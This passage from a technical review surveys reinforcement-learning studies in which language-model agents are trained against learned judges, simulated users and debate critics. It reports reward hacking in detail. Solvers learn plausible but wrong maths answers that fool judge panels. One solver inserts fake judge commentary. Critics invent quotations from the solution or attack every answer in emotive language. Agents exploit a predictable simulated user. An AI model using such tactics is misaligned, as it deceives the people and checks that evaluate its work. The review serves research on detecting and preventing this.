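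Human annotators checked the judge on 100 conversations, and its goal scores correlated with theirs at 0.93. That figure pools all the conversations, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable for every opponent.

### A less predictable simulated user

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested variety more directly, in a setting without a learned judge. Their agents handle service requests, such as changing a booking, by editing a database while talking to a simulated user. The reward depends on how close the database comes to a known correct state:

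$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(D_t, D_0)}{D_0 + \epsilon},$$

where $D_t$ is the number of rows in which the database differs from the target after turn $t$, $D_0$ is the number at the start, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each successful operation earns the change in $P_t$, and an operation that breaks a rule earns a penalty. Charming the user earns nothing unless the right rows change.

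The comparison varied the simulated user's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. If the model gives word $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Suppose only two words are possible and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the user picks the higher-scoring word 73 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it picks the other word only about once in 22,000 times.

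An agent trained with the simulated user at 0.1 gained reward faster and reached a higher level than one trained with the user at 1.0. But the first agent's performance got worse on τ²-Bench, a separate test of customer-service agents, while the agent trained with the less predictable user remained robust. Zeng and colleagues call this problem user-simulator hacking. For example, an agent may learn a phrasing that reliably gets extra hints from the simulated user.

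The reward is a database check, so the low-temperature agent's high training scores came from completing more tasks, not from judge error. But it completed them partly by relying on how one user would reply, so a verifiable reward doesn't prevent over-adaptation to a co-player. With a learned judge, the same training curve could reflect over-adaptation, judge error or both. Telling them apart would require both a new partner and an independent check of the outcome.

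This is the clearest evidence here that variety helps, though the variety is modest. A higher temperature changes how one model phrases its replies and sometimes what it decides, but it does not add users with different habits. In Zeng and colleagues' main results, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user both in training and on τ²-Bench. The increase in success rate from 40.7 per cent for the base model to 79.5 per cent for their best agent therefore shows transfer to new tasks more than to new users.

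### Private conventions

An agent can also train with many partners and still learn little from them, because agents that learn together may settle on private conventions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained through self-play or in a population worked very well with partners trained the same way. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker in a study with real people.

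Fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trains many pairs of agents in separate runs, so that each run can settle on its own way of sharing the work. It then freezes copies from the beginning, middle and end of each run and trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners. In Overcooked, the new agent did better with people than agents trained through self-play, together in a population, or with an imitation of human players.

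An example shows why this can work even if no training partner resembles a person. Suppose some partners treat "fine" as closing a deal, and others wait for a written summary. An agent earns 1 if it follows its partner's convention and 0 if it follows the wrong one. It can also ask whether the deal is settled, which takes time but earns 0.8 with any partner. If a share $p$ of the training partners accept "fine", relying on that word earns $p$ on average, so asking is better whenever $p < 0.8$.

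An agent trained with a single partner never learns to ask how its partner wants to close a deal, and neither does one trained with a hundred partners who share a convention. If three partners in ten want a summary, the agent learns to ask, and this habit will also help it with people who close deals in another way.

### Realistic partners

The benefit of asking depends on people answering as the training partners did. If half of the people find the question pushy and leave, asking earns only 0.4. A mixture of simulated users who are all patient would not reveal this, no matter how many conventions they followed.

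*MIMESIS* (2026) supports more realistic simulated users as the remedy. Training with one well-modelled simulated user gave better results with nine unseen users than training with a stronger general model playing the user. General models are poor substitutes for customers when they are more patient, explicit and cooperative than the people they imitate. A stronger model may write better replies but be no more likely to misunderstand a question or abandon a conversation.

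Developers can make a simulator resemble real users by fitting it to their recorded conversations, but the simulator then has the same weakness as a reward model. The recordings show how people responded to earlier agents. As the new agent learns tactics that those people never encountered, the simulator has to extrapolate their reactions, and the agent can exploit the errors. Even a realistic simulator therefore needs some variety in its replies, and it needs to be fitted to new recordings as the agent changes.

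The results from Overcooked and *MIMESIS* support different conclusions, perhaps because the two tasks require different things of a partner. In Overcooked, people mainly differ in skill and in how they divide the work, and separately trained agents differ in similar ways. An agent that learns to watch its partner and adjust can use that habit with anyone. In a sale or a complaint, the outcome may depend on impatience, distrust or a half-remembered policy, which general-purpose models may never show. Variety helps when the differences among training partners reward a generally useful habit. If all the partners lack the human reaction that decides the outcome, a single realistic partner is more useful than many additional models.

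Realistic partners can also help the judge score accurately. If labellers compared conversations with people, a realistic partner keeps training conversations closer to the transcripts they saw, whereas partners from many model families widen the range of conversations the judge has to score.

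## Judge errors under self-play, and opponents who inform the judge

If an error in the judge raises a policy's score with every partner, varying the partners cannot expose it. An opponent could still reduce the error by saying something in the transcript that helps the judge reach the right verdict. The best evidence on both points comes from mathematics problems, where researchers can check every final answer even though training uses only the judge's verdicts.

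### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged them without seeing the correct solution. Training made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model acts as both author and judge and has no opponent. A hidden check, which did not influence training, compared the final answers with the known solutions.

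The model had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The table gives results on 1,319 test questions. The first two rows average three training runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

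If a share $c$ of answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share $u$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $v$ of the correct ones, its pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-c)\,u - c\,v.$$

This gap cannot exceed $1-c$, the share of wrong answers. With accuracy near 0.20, the limit is about 0.80, and training brought the gap to 0.735.

On a smaller set of questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 per cent of those written afterwards, so the answers themselves had changed. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and tidily structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap stayed flat and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward was the cause.

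This is a single preprint, and the effect is much smaller in less artificial conditions. When the model reasoned normally, its accuracy was 84 per cent and the gap was only about 0.09. The judge still accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers, so the gap shrank mainly because there were fewer of them. In a repetition with a Gemma model, two of five training runs showed no inflation.

### Why a panel shares the error

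A panel of judges seems a natural defence, because a trick that works on one model may fail on another. Zhou had other models judge the same answers without further training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

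These figures come from the training run in which the panel did best. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers after training. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, from 56 to 85 per cent.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to the same signal $s$, how plausible an answer looks. Let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with plausibility $s$. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, the share of wrong answers that all three members of a panel accept is at least the product of their separate shares:

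$$\overline{q_1 q_2 q_3} \;\ge\; \bar q_1\,\bar q_2\,\bar q_3,$$

where a bar marks an average over all wrong answers.

The right-hand side is what the panel would accept if its members' errors were unrelated. Suppose half of the wrong answers look clumsy and half look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 10 per cent of the clumsy ones and 90 per cent of the plausible ones. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5 per cent. In this panel, all three accept 36.5 per cent. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, that rises to 73 per cent, and a majority vote would accept 97 per cent.

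Under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the share of them that the panel accepts. However, the proof depends mainly on the assumption that the judges share a single signal. A judge that checked the arithmetic would reject some answers that look very plausible, so the proof would not apply to a panel that included it.

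Zhou's measurements also suggest that shared errors were only part of the problem. Three judges with the same individual rates of accepting wrong answers, but independent errors, would have accepted 24 per cent of wrong answers before training and 47 per cent after it. The actual panel accepted 44 per cent before and 55 per cent after. Much of the failure after training therefore came from how often each judge individually accepted wrong answers by then.

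Related errors also limit panels on ordinary text that nobody has optimised against a judge. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas independent judges with the same individual errors would have reached about 94 per cent. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

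A panel of judges can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling products was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but beat every individual member. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Using different families may not be enough to avoid shared errors, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that family, prompt style and training seed did not by themselves explain the shared errors.

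### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found that changing the order in which the judge worked was more effective. When told to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and could accept only a match, it accepted 1.2 per cent. The judge could see the candidate's answer in both cases.

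A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge solved 93 per cent of them, which puts the limit at 7 per cent. Under the earlier instruction, it accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. That is so far above the limit that the candidate's answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

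Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method needs a judge that can do the task. In a programming test, Zhou picked the candidate the judge rated highest out of 16 and measured how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the real one. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with eight billion parameters. It increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The maths experiment favoured the method, because the model that answered 20 per cent of questions correctly in the short format could solve 93 per cent as a judge. Extra room to work may also explain part of the improvement. In the repetition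 with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 and could reason.

A negotiation has no single final answer to match. A judge could perhaps commit to a list of criteria before reading the transcript, but Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

### A rival does not correct the judge

Zhou varied the judges but not the opponents, so the study gives only indirect evidence about opponent populations. If a judge reads each answer separately, an opponent cannot affect its verdict on that answer. Ranking the answers against a larger set of rivals would not help, because every rival can gain by becoming more plausible. This reward for plausibility is the recurring error $a_i$, and strategy F was an extreme case of it.

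Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a more direct test, a preliminary experiment, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One policy wrote two solutions to the same maths problem, and the judge chose the one it considered better. The chosen solution earned 1 and the other 0, as in a zero-sum game. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, although the researchers had expected a correct solution to expose the flaws of an incorrect one beside it. This happened because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

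Varying the problems may not reduce such errors much either. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in reward carried over to new problems better when they trained with a judge than when they trained with verified answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### A critic in the transcript

An opponent can help the judge by pointing out flaws in the other agent's output. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training agents by self-play in a zero-sum debate. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported that training language models this way made the judge more accurate.

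In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and the critic read it and argued against it. The judge, a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favoured the solver, the solver earned $r$ and the critic $1-r$. The experiments used the problems' correct answers only for evaluation, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

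| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's reward and training on verified answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs, which differed in word limits and prompts, and compared them with three runs without a critic and one run with verified answers. They also treated several answers to the same question as independent, which they acknowledge makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

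They consider the behaviour after the peak more important. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer with no correct answers to check against would not know when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

To follow the judge's quality, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth. As before, let $c$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $u$ the share of wrong ones accepted and $v$ the share of correct ones rejected. If the judge accepts a share $m$ of all solutions, the coefficient equals

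$$(1-u-v)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{m\,(1-m)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Zhou's results imply that the Qwen judge's score fell from about 0.28 to 0.09. In the DeepMind experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and took much longer to decline with one.

The transcripts suggest that the critic prevented the solver from learning to impersonate the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert commentary written as if by the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the late solutions did not contain such commentary, and the judge kept checking the solution step by step, although the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

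Slower learning may account for some of the difference. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes less at each step would take more steps to find the judge's weaknesses. Running the baseline at the same lower rate would help separate this effect from the critic's.

### Play between checkpoints

In self-play, the win rate can stay steady while solver and critic are both still learning at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by matching each solver checkpoint with critics from 5 per cent of the training run earlier and 5 per cent later. Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed solver for roughly the first quarter. After that the results levelled off, with no clear cycles.

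These matches cover only a small part of a payoff table, near the diagonal. They would show rapid cycling but, like SPIRAL's comparison of nearby checkpoints, could miss slower forgetting. The same judge decided the matches, so the levelling-off shows only that the players had stopped improving according to that judge. The separate accuracy figures are needed to show that the solver was still right.

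### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without restrictions on the players will by default lead them to exploit the judge. They acknowledge that a limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

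One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. With this prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training, because it earned nothing for agreeing. Instead, it looked for skipped steps, which was often useful, and quibbled over the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic went further and invented quotations from the solution. The weakened judge was most accurate when it saw both a critique and the solver's rebuttal, less accurate with the critique alone, and least accurate with neither. With the rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal had not further improved the standard judge's accuracy.

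In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), critics exploited the judge throughout training. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an easier set of maths problems, with one run per format. With a weaker Llama judge, solvers trained with a critic became more accurate than those trained without one. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it agreed with the solver in the first and declared the solution incorrect in the second.

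The solver's accuracy can rise even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as correct solutions earn more on average than wrong ones. If an accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one 0, and the judge rejects 90 per cent of correct solutions and 98 per cent of wrong ones, a correct solution earns 0.10 on average and a wrong one 0.02. This difference disappears if the critic gets every solution rejected, because all solutions then earn 0.

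Kenton and colleagues think the difference comes partly from the starting point. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and Wells and colleagues had restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which rewarded the critic only for rejection and gave it the last word. Those rules alone cannot explain the difference, since the DeepMind critic had the same incentive and also spoke last. The tight word limits may have mattered more, because the critic dominated in much the same way in the DeepMind runs without them. The two studies therefore disagree less than their main results suggest.

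### When criticism is evidence

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of wrong solutions and 97 per cent of correct ones. A critic persuades it to reject a share $d$ of the wrong solutions it would have accepted, and a share $f$ of the correct ones. The judge now accepts $0.90(1-d)$ of wrong solutions and $0.97(1-f)$ of correct ones.

| Critic | $d$ | $f$ | Wrong accepted | Correct accepted | Difference |
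|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
| Finds real flaws | 0.60 | 0.05 | 36% | 92% | 56 points |
| Equally persuasive either way | 0.60 | 0.60 | 36% | 39% | 3 points |

Both critics make the judge stricter, but only the one that finds real flaws makes it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critics in the study by Wells and colleagues moved towards the last row. An informative critic changes the text on which the judge bases its verdict, so it can reduce the recurring error $a_i$, which averaging over many opponents cannot do.

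Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when this happens. Without training any models, they compared judges' verdicts with and without a critic on programming tasks and visual puzzles with known answers. A critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same.

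In the pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. Both conditions are measurable before training, but the critic's ability and honesty can change once the critic is rewarded based on the judge's verdict.

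A critic that can recognise wrong solutions does not necessarily help the judge, either. Kenton and colleagues kept the solver frozen and used correct answers to train a critic, which learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or changed its verdict too rarely.

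### More than one critic

A population of critics would give the judge more chances to see a flaw. If each of three critics independently exposes 30 per cent of wrong solutions, together they expose 66 per cent. More critics would also mean more false objections. If each critic independently persuades the judge to reject 5 per cent of correct solutions, and one success is enough for rejection, the judge rejects 14 per cent of them. At 20 per cent each, it rejects 49 per cent. Critics from one model family would probably miss many of the same flaws, so together they would expose fewer wrong solutions than the 66 per cent figure suggests.

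The closest test is *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment. It used selection instead of training. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then select the solution that did best against an ordinary critique, or against the most damaging of about ten critiques.

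Adding a critic generally raised the accuracy of the selected solution. Selecting the strongest critiques added almost no further accuracy on average, but the effect varied between questions. Stronger critiques helped on five of ten programming questions because they were more likely to find a specific input that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them lowered accuracy.

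A persuasive counterexample can itself be wrong. One program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit both ends of a three-point line, starting from the middle, and its formula gave 6. The judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct when shown a critique that supported 6, and zero when shown one that put the answer at 4. The correct answer is 5, so the second critique was right to reject the program but miscalculated the value.

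A follow-up experiment compared two uses of additional critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal. Using the same number to find the most damaging one made little difference, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. This supports using several critics, but only because averaging reduces the noise in the judge's response to any one critique. It doesn't remove errors that none of the critiques corrects. The critiques also came from one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics with different training.

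The evidence conflicts on whether the critic has to keep learning. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed, prompted critic was usually sufficient. In preliminary training runs at DeepMind, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. The difference may come from the solver. Many steps of reinforcement learning can teach a solver what a particular critic tends to overlook, but selecting among finished solutions cannot.

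Stored critics with different habits might make that kind of over-adaptation harder, which is the strongest reason to try a population here. Neither group trained a solver against a population of critics. A fair test would give every solver the same number of critiques, either from the current critic alone or from a mixture of current and stored critics, and measure accuracy with an answer checker. It would also need a rule for admitting critics to the population. If the judge's verdicts decided admission, as they do for an exploiter, the population would fill with critics that win by length or invented quotations. A developer could instead admit the critics that best separate right from wrong solutions on a small set with known answers.

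Several critics would also be expensive. Arcadia Alignment used 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500 per question. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate, so one well-informed critic may be the better use of a limited budget.

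## Updating the judge while the population grows

A critic can add evidence to a transcript, but it doesn't change the judge. Developers can also refit the judge on newer play as the population grows. This directly addresses a stale judge, but it also affects the population, because the method chose the opponents in it using the old judge's payoffs.

### Rescoring the payoff table

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change how well it fits the labels. Two reward models fitted to similar labels can therefore give the same transcript different scores. Suppose the old judge gave buyer A an average of 7 against a certain seller, and the new judge gives a newly trained buyer B a 6. If the new judge scores everything 2 points lower than the old one, it would give A a 5, so B is the better buyer even though the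 table ranks A first. Measuring each judge's scores relative to its scores on a fixed set of reference transcripts would correct this uniform shift. It would not correct entries where the new judge ranks play differently, which are the reason for refitting the judge.

Strategy F shows the effect on the choice of opponents. The judge wrongly scored F as beating rock, paper and scissors, and PSRO ended with everyone playing F. Suppose new labels teach the judge that F loses to all three. If the developers keep the old table, PSRO still puts all the weight on F, and the next learner trains only against an opponent that any of the three beats. If they rescore the table, F's weight drops to zero and the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors returns without further training.

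Prioritised sampling has the same problem. Suppose the old judge gave a learner 95 per cent of its games against one opponent, and the new judge gives it 50 per cent. With $p = 2$, that opponent's weight should rise a hundredfold, from $(1-0.95)^2 = 0.0025$ to $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. Until the developers rescore the games, the learner will hardly ever meet an opponent that it beats only half the time.

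Rescoring doesn't require new conversations, because the stored policies haven't changed. A population of twelve has 78 pairings, counting each member against itself, so with 200 stored transcripts per pairing, the new judge must score 15,600 transcripts after every update. Adding a thirteenth member creates 13 more pairings and requires 2,600 new conversations. With a hundred members, each update requires rescoring about a million transcripts.

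Lanier and colleagues' result about which payoffs matter can reduce the amount of rescoring. If the equilibrium mixture uses three of the twelve members, only 33 pairings, or 6,600 transcripts, include at least one of them. The new judge may favour a different mixture, so developers would have to solve the table again and rescore the pairings of any member that has entered the mixture. They would repeat this until every pairing that includes a mixture member has been rescored.

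Rescoring corrects the payoffs but doesn't retrain the policies. Each member was trained to score well under an earlier judge and may be far from a best response under the new one, so the population still needs new members.

### How often to update

The table compares three schedules over 1,000 training steps, assuming the population stays at twelve and the developers rescore every pairing after each update.

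| Schedule | Updates | Transcripts rescored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 0 | 0 | The judge becomes stale |
| Refit every 250 steps | 4 | 62,400 | The judge can become stale between refits |
| Co-training at every step | 1,000 | 15.6 million | The reward changes while each policy learns |

Periodically refitting the judge, only between training runs, keeps the reward fixed while each new PSRO policy trains, whereas continuous co-training changes the reward during the run.

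More frequent updates can also make training worse. Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward model on reweighted old labels and got better results refitting every 100,000 training samples than every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect the cause is the value function, which predicts future reward. It starts afresh after each refit and is inaccurate at first.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied periodically refitting a reward model with new labels. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a policy on a reward model fitted to human preferences. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a large "gold" reward model chose between them in place of people. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a much smaller reward model to these choices and trained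 a policy with 410 million parameters on its scores.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the same starting point kept positive gold scores even at similar distances. The small model's scores also moved closer to the gold scores with each round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under all the settings Wolf and colleagues chose.

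Fitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels helped less, as did sampling from all rounds to build a dataset the size of one round. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others, which probably explains much of its advantage. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters, but it came close to matching pooled labels when they had 160 million.

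Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the bad behaviors they had learned from earlier reward models, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement but didn't match a full restart. A full restart discards progress, but this matters less in a population because the older policies remain available as opponents.

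Ackermann and colleagues tested how much an update can achieve without new labels. They used a reweighted reward model and also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the original policy to the most recent one. The table shows the two changes separately on the summarisation task. Each row is a single training run, evaluated by a gold model.

| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
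|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Reference moved and reward model refitted once | 68.6% |
| Reference moved and reward model refitted twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the total 12-point gain. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to limit noise. A labelled pair that the current policy was a billion times as likely to produce therefore counted at most about 2 per cent more. The full method beat standard training on every base model they tried, but these results are weaker evidence for reweighting than the overall gains suggest.

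### Updates without human labels

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, updated the reward model without collecting new labels. After each policy update, they assumed that the new policy's answer to a prompt was better than the old policy's, and refitted the reward model on these pairs together with some earlier data. They removed pairs in which the existing reward model strongly preferred the old policy's answer.

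The final policy had a length-corrected win rate of 54.1 per cent on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. A policy trained for three rounds with a fixed reward model reached 47.2 per cent, although it had more training data. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent after two updates, almost entirely because its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 86.4 to 95.7 per cent.

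The assumption that newer answers are better fails when the policy has been reward hacking. If the policy has just learned F, the method labels F as better than the honest play it replaced. The filter doesn't remove these pairs, because it relies on the same reward model that overrated F. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited iteration may lead to over-optimisation.

Cycles are another problem. A new member may be the best response to the current mixture and still lose to older members, as paper does to scissors. Labelling its play as better in general would train the judge on the same mistaken assumption that makes naive self-play cycle.

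### Scoring criteria that change with the policy

A rubric lists scoring criteria and the points for each. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points. As a policy improves, its answers may meet nearly every criterion on a fixed rubric and so receive almost the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric generator alongside the policy, updating both at every step. The policy's reward is its average score across several generated rubrics. The generator receives a higher reward for rubrics that distinguish between the policy's answers, contain varied criteria, resemble a reference rubric prepared in advance, and help the policy revise its answers. A second version omits the reference rubrics. The table gives percentages for a four-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions.

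| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Co-trained rubrics, with references | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Co-trained rubrics, without references | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

HealthBench Hard comes from the same collection as the training questions. RaR-Medicine has other medical questions, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Without the references, the co-trained model kept most of the gain on HealthBench Hard but scored well below the base model on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench. A developer who watched only HealthBench Hard would have missed the drop. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also used the same language model to apply the rubrics in training and evaluation, so the comparison is not fully independent.

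*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RACE, which trains the policy until the rewards stop being informative because too many groups of answers receive high and nearly equal scores. It then trains the rubric generator until the rubrics stop improving, and returns to the policy. A smaller language model, frozen throughout, applies the rubrics.

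RACE averaged 73.0 per cent on eight benchmarks. An earlier method that alternated between fixed phases of 50 steps averaged 71.3, and training with fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. When Chen and colleagues replaced only RACE's switching rule with fixed alternation, its average fell to 71.3. Under the original rule, policy phases shortened from an average of 27 steps in the first half of training to 21 in the second, which suggests that a suitable update interval changes during a run.

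However, the switching rule detects a lack of variation in the scores, not errors. A judge that scores wrong answers well above right ones produces plenty of variation, so it may never trigger an update. The generator's training also tends to preserve such errors. RACE stores the answers that an old rubric scored highest and lowest, then rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between their scores and penalises it for reversing their order. If the old rubric ranked F above honest play, a new rubric that corrected the ranking would lose reward.

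### What co-players change

All these experiments trained a single policy to answer prompts, with no co-player whose behaviour could change. The results support refitting and pooling labels in that setting, but several assumptions are weaker in a population.

In each round of their experiments, Wolf and colleagues labeled answers from the latest policy and refitted the judge, which then scored only one policy in training. A population contains many policies, and each can produce different transcripts with different partners, so a round of labels from the newest member against itself would miss most of these transcripts.

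Pooling old labels was also safe because the gold model always labeled a given answer the same way. Once sellers learn to bluff, the correct label for a given transcript can change, so developers would need a record of which seller wrote it, or of that seller's real cost, to correct or discard old labels.

Reweighting becomes harder because it requires the probability that each writer would produce its part of the transcript. Developers usually cannot obtain these probabilities for people or for models they can use only through another company's service. The weights also multiply across writers. If the current buyer and seller are each three times as likely as before to write their part of each transcript in a pair, the pair's weight is 81, compared with 9 if only the buyer has changed.

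Repeated refitting may not converge even with one policy. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy on it, labelling the results and refitting gives back the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model under several conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet this condition, since a small change in scores can make a different answer the best one. With co-players, what the policies write could change even more, because each policy also responds to changes in the others.

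### Shared blind spots

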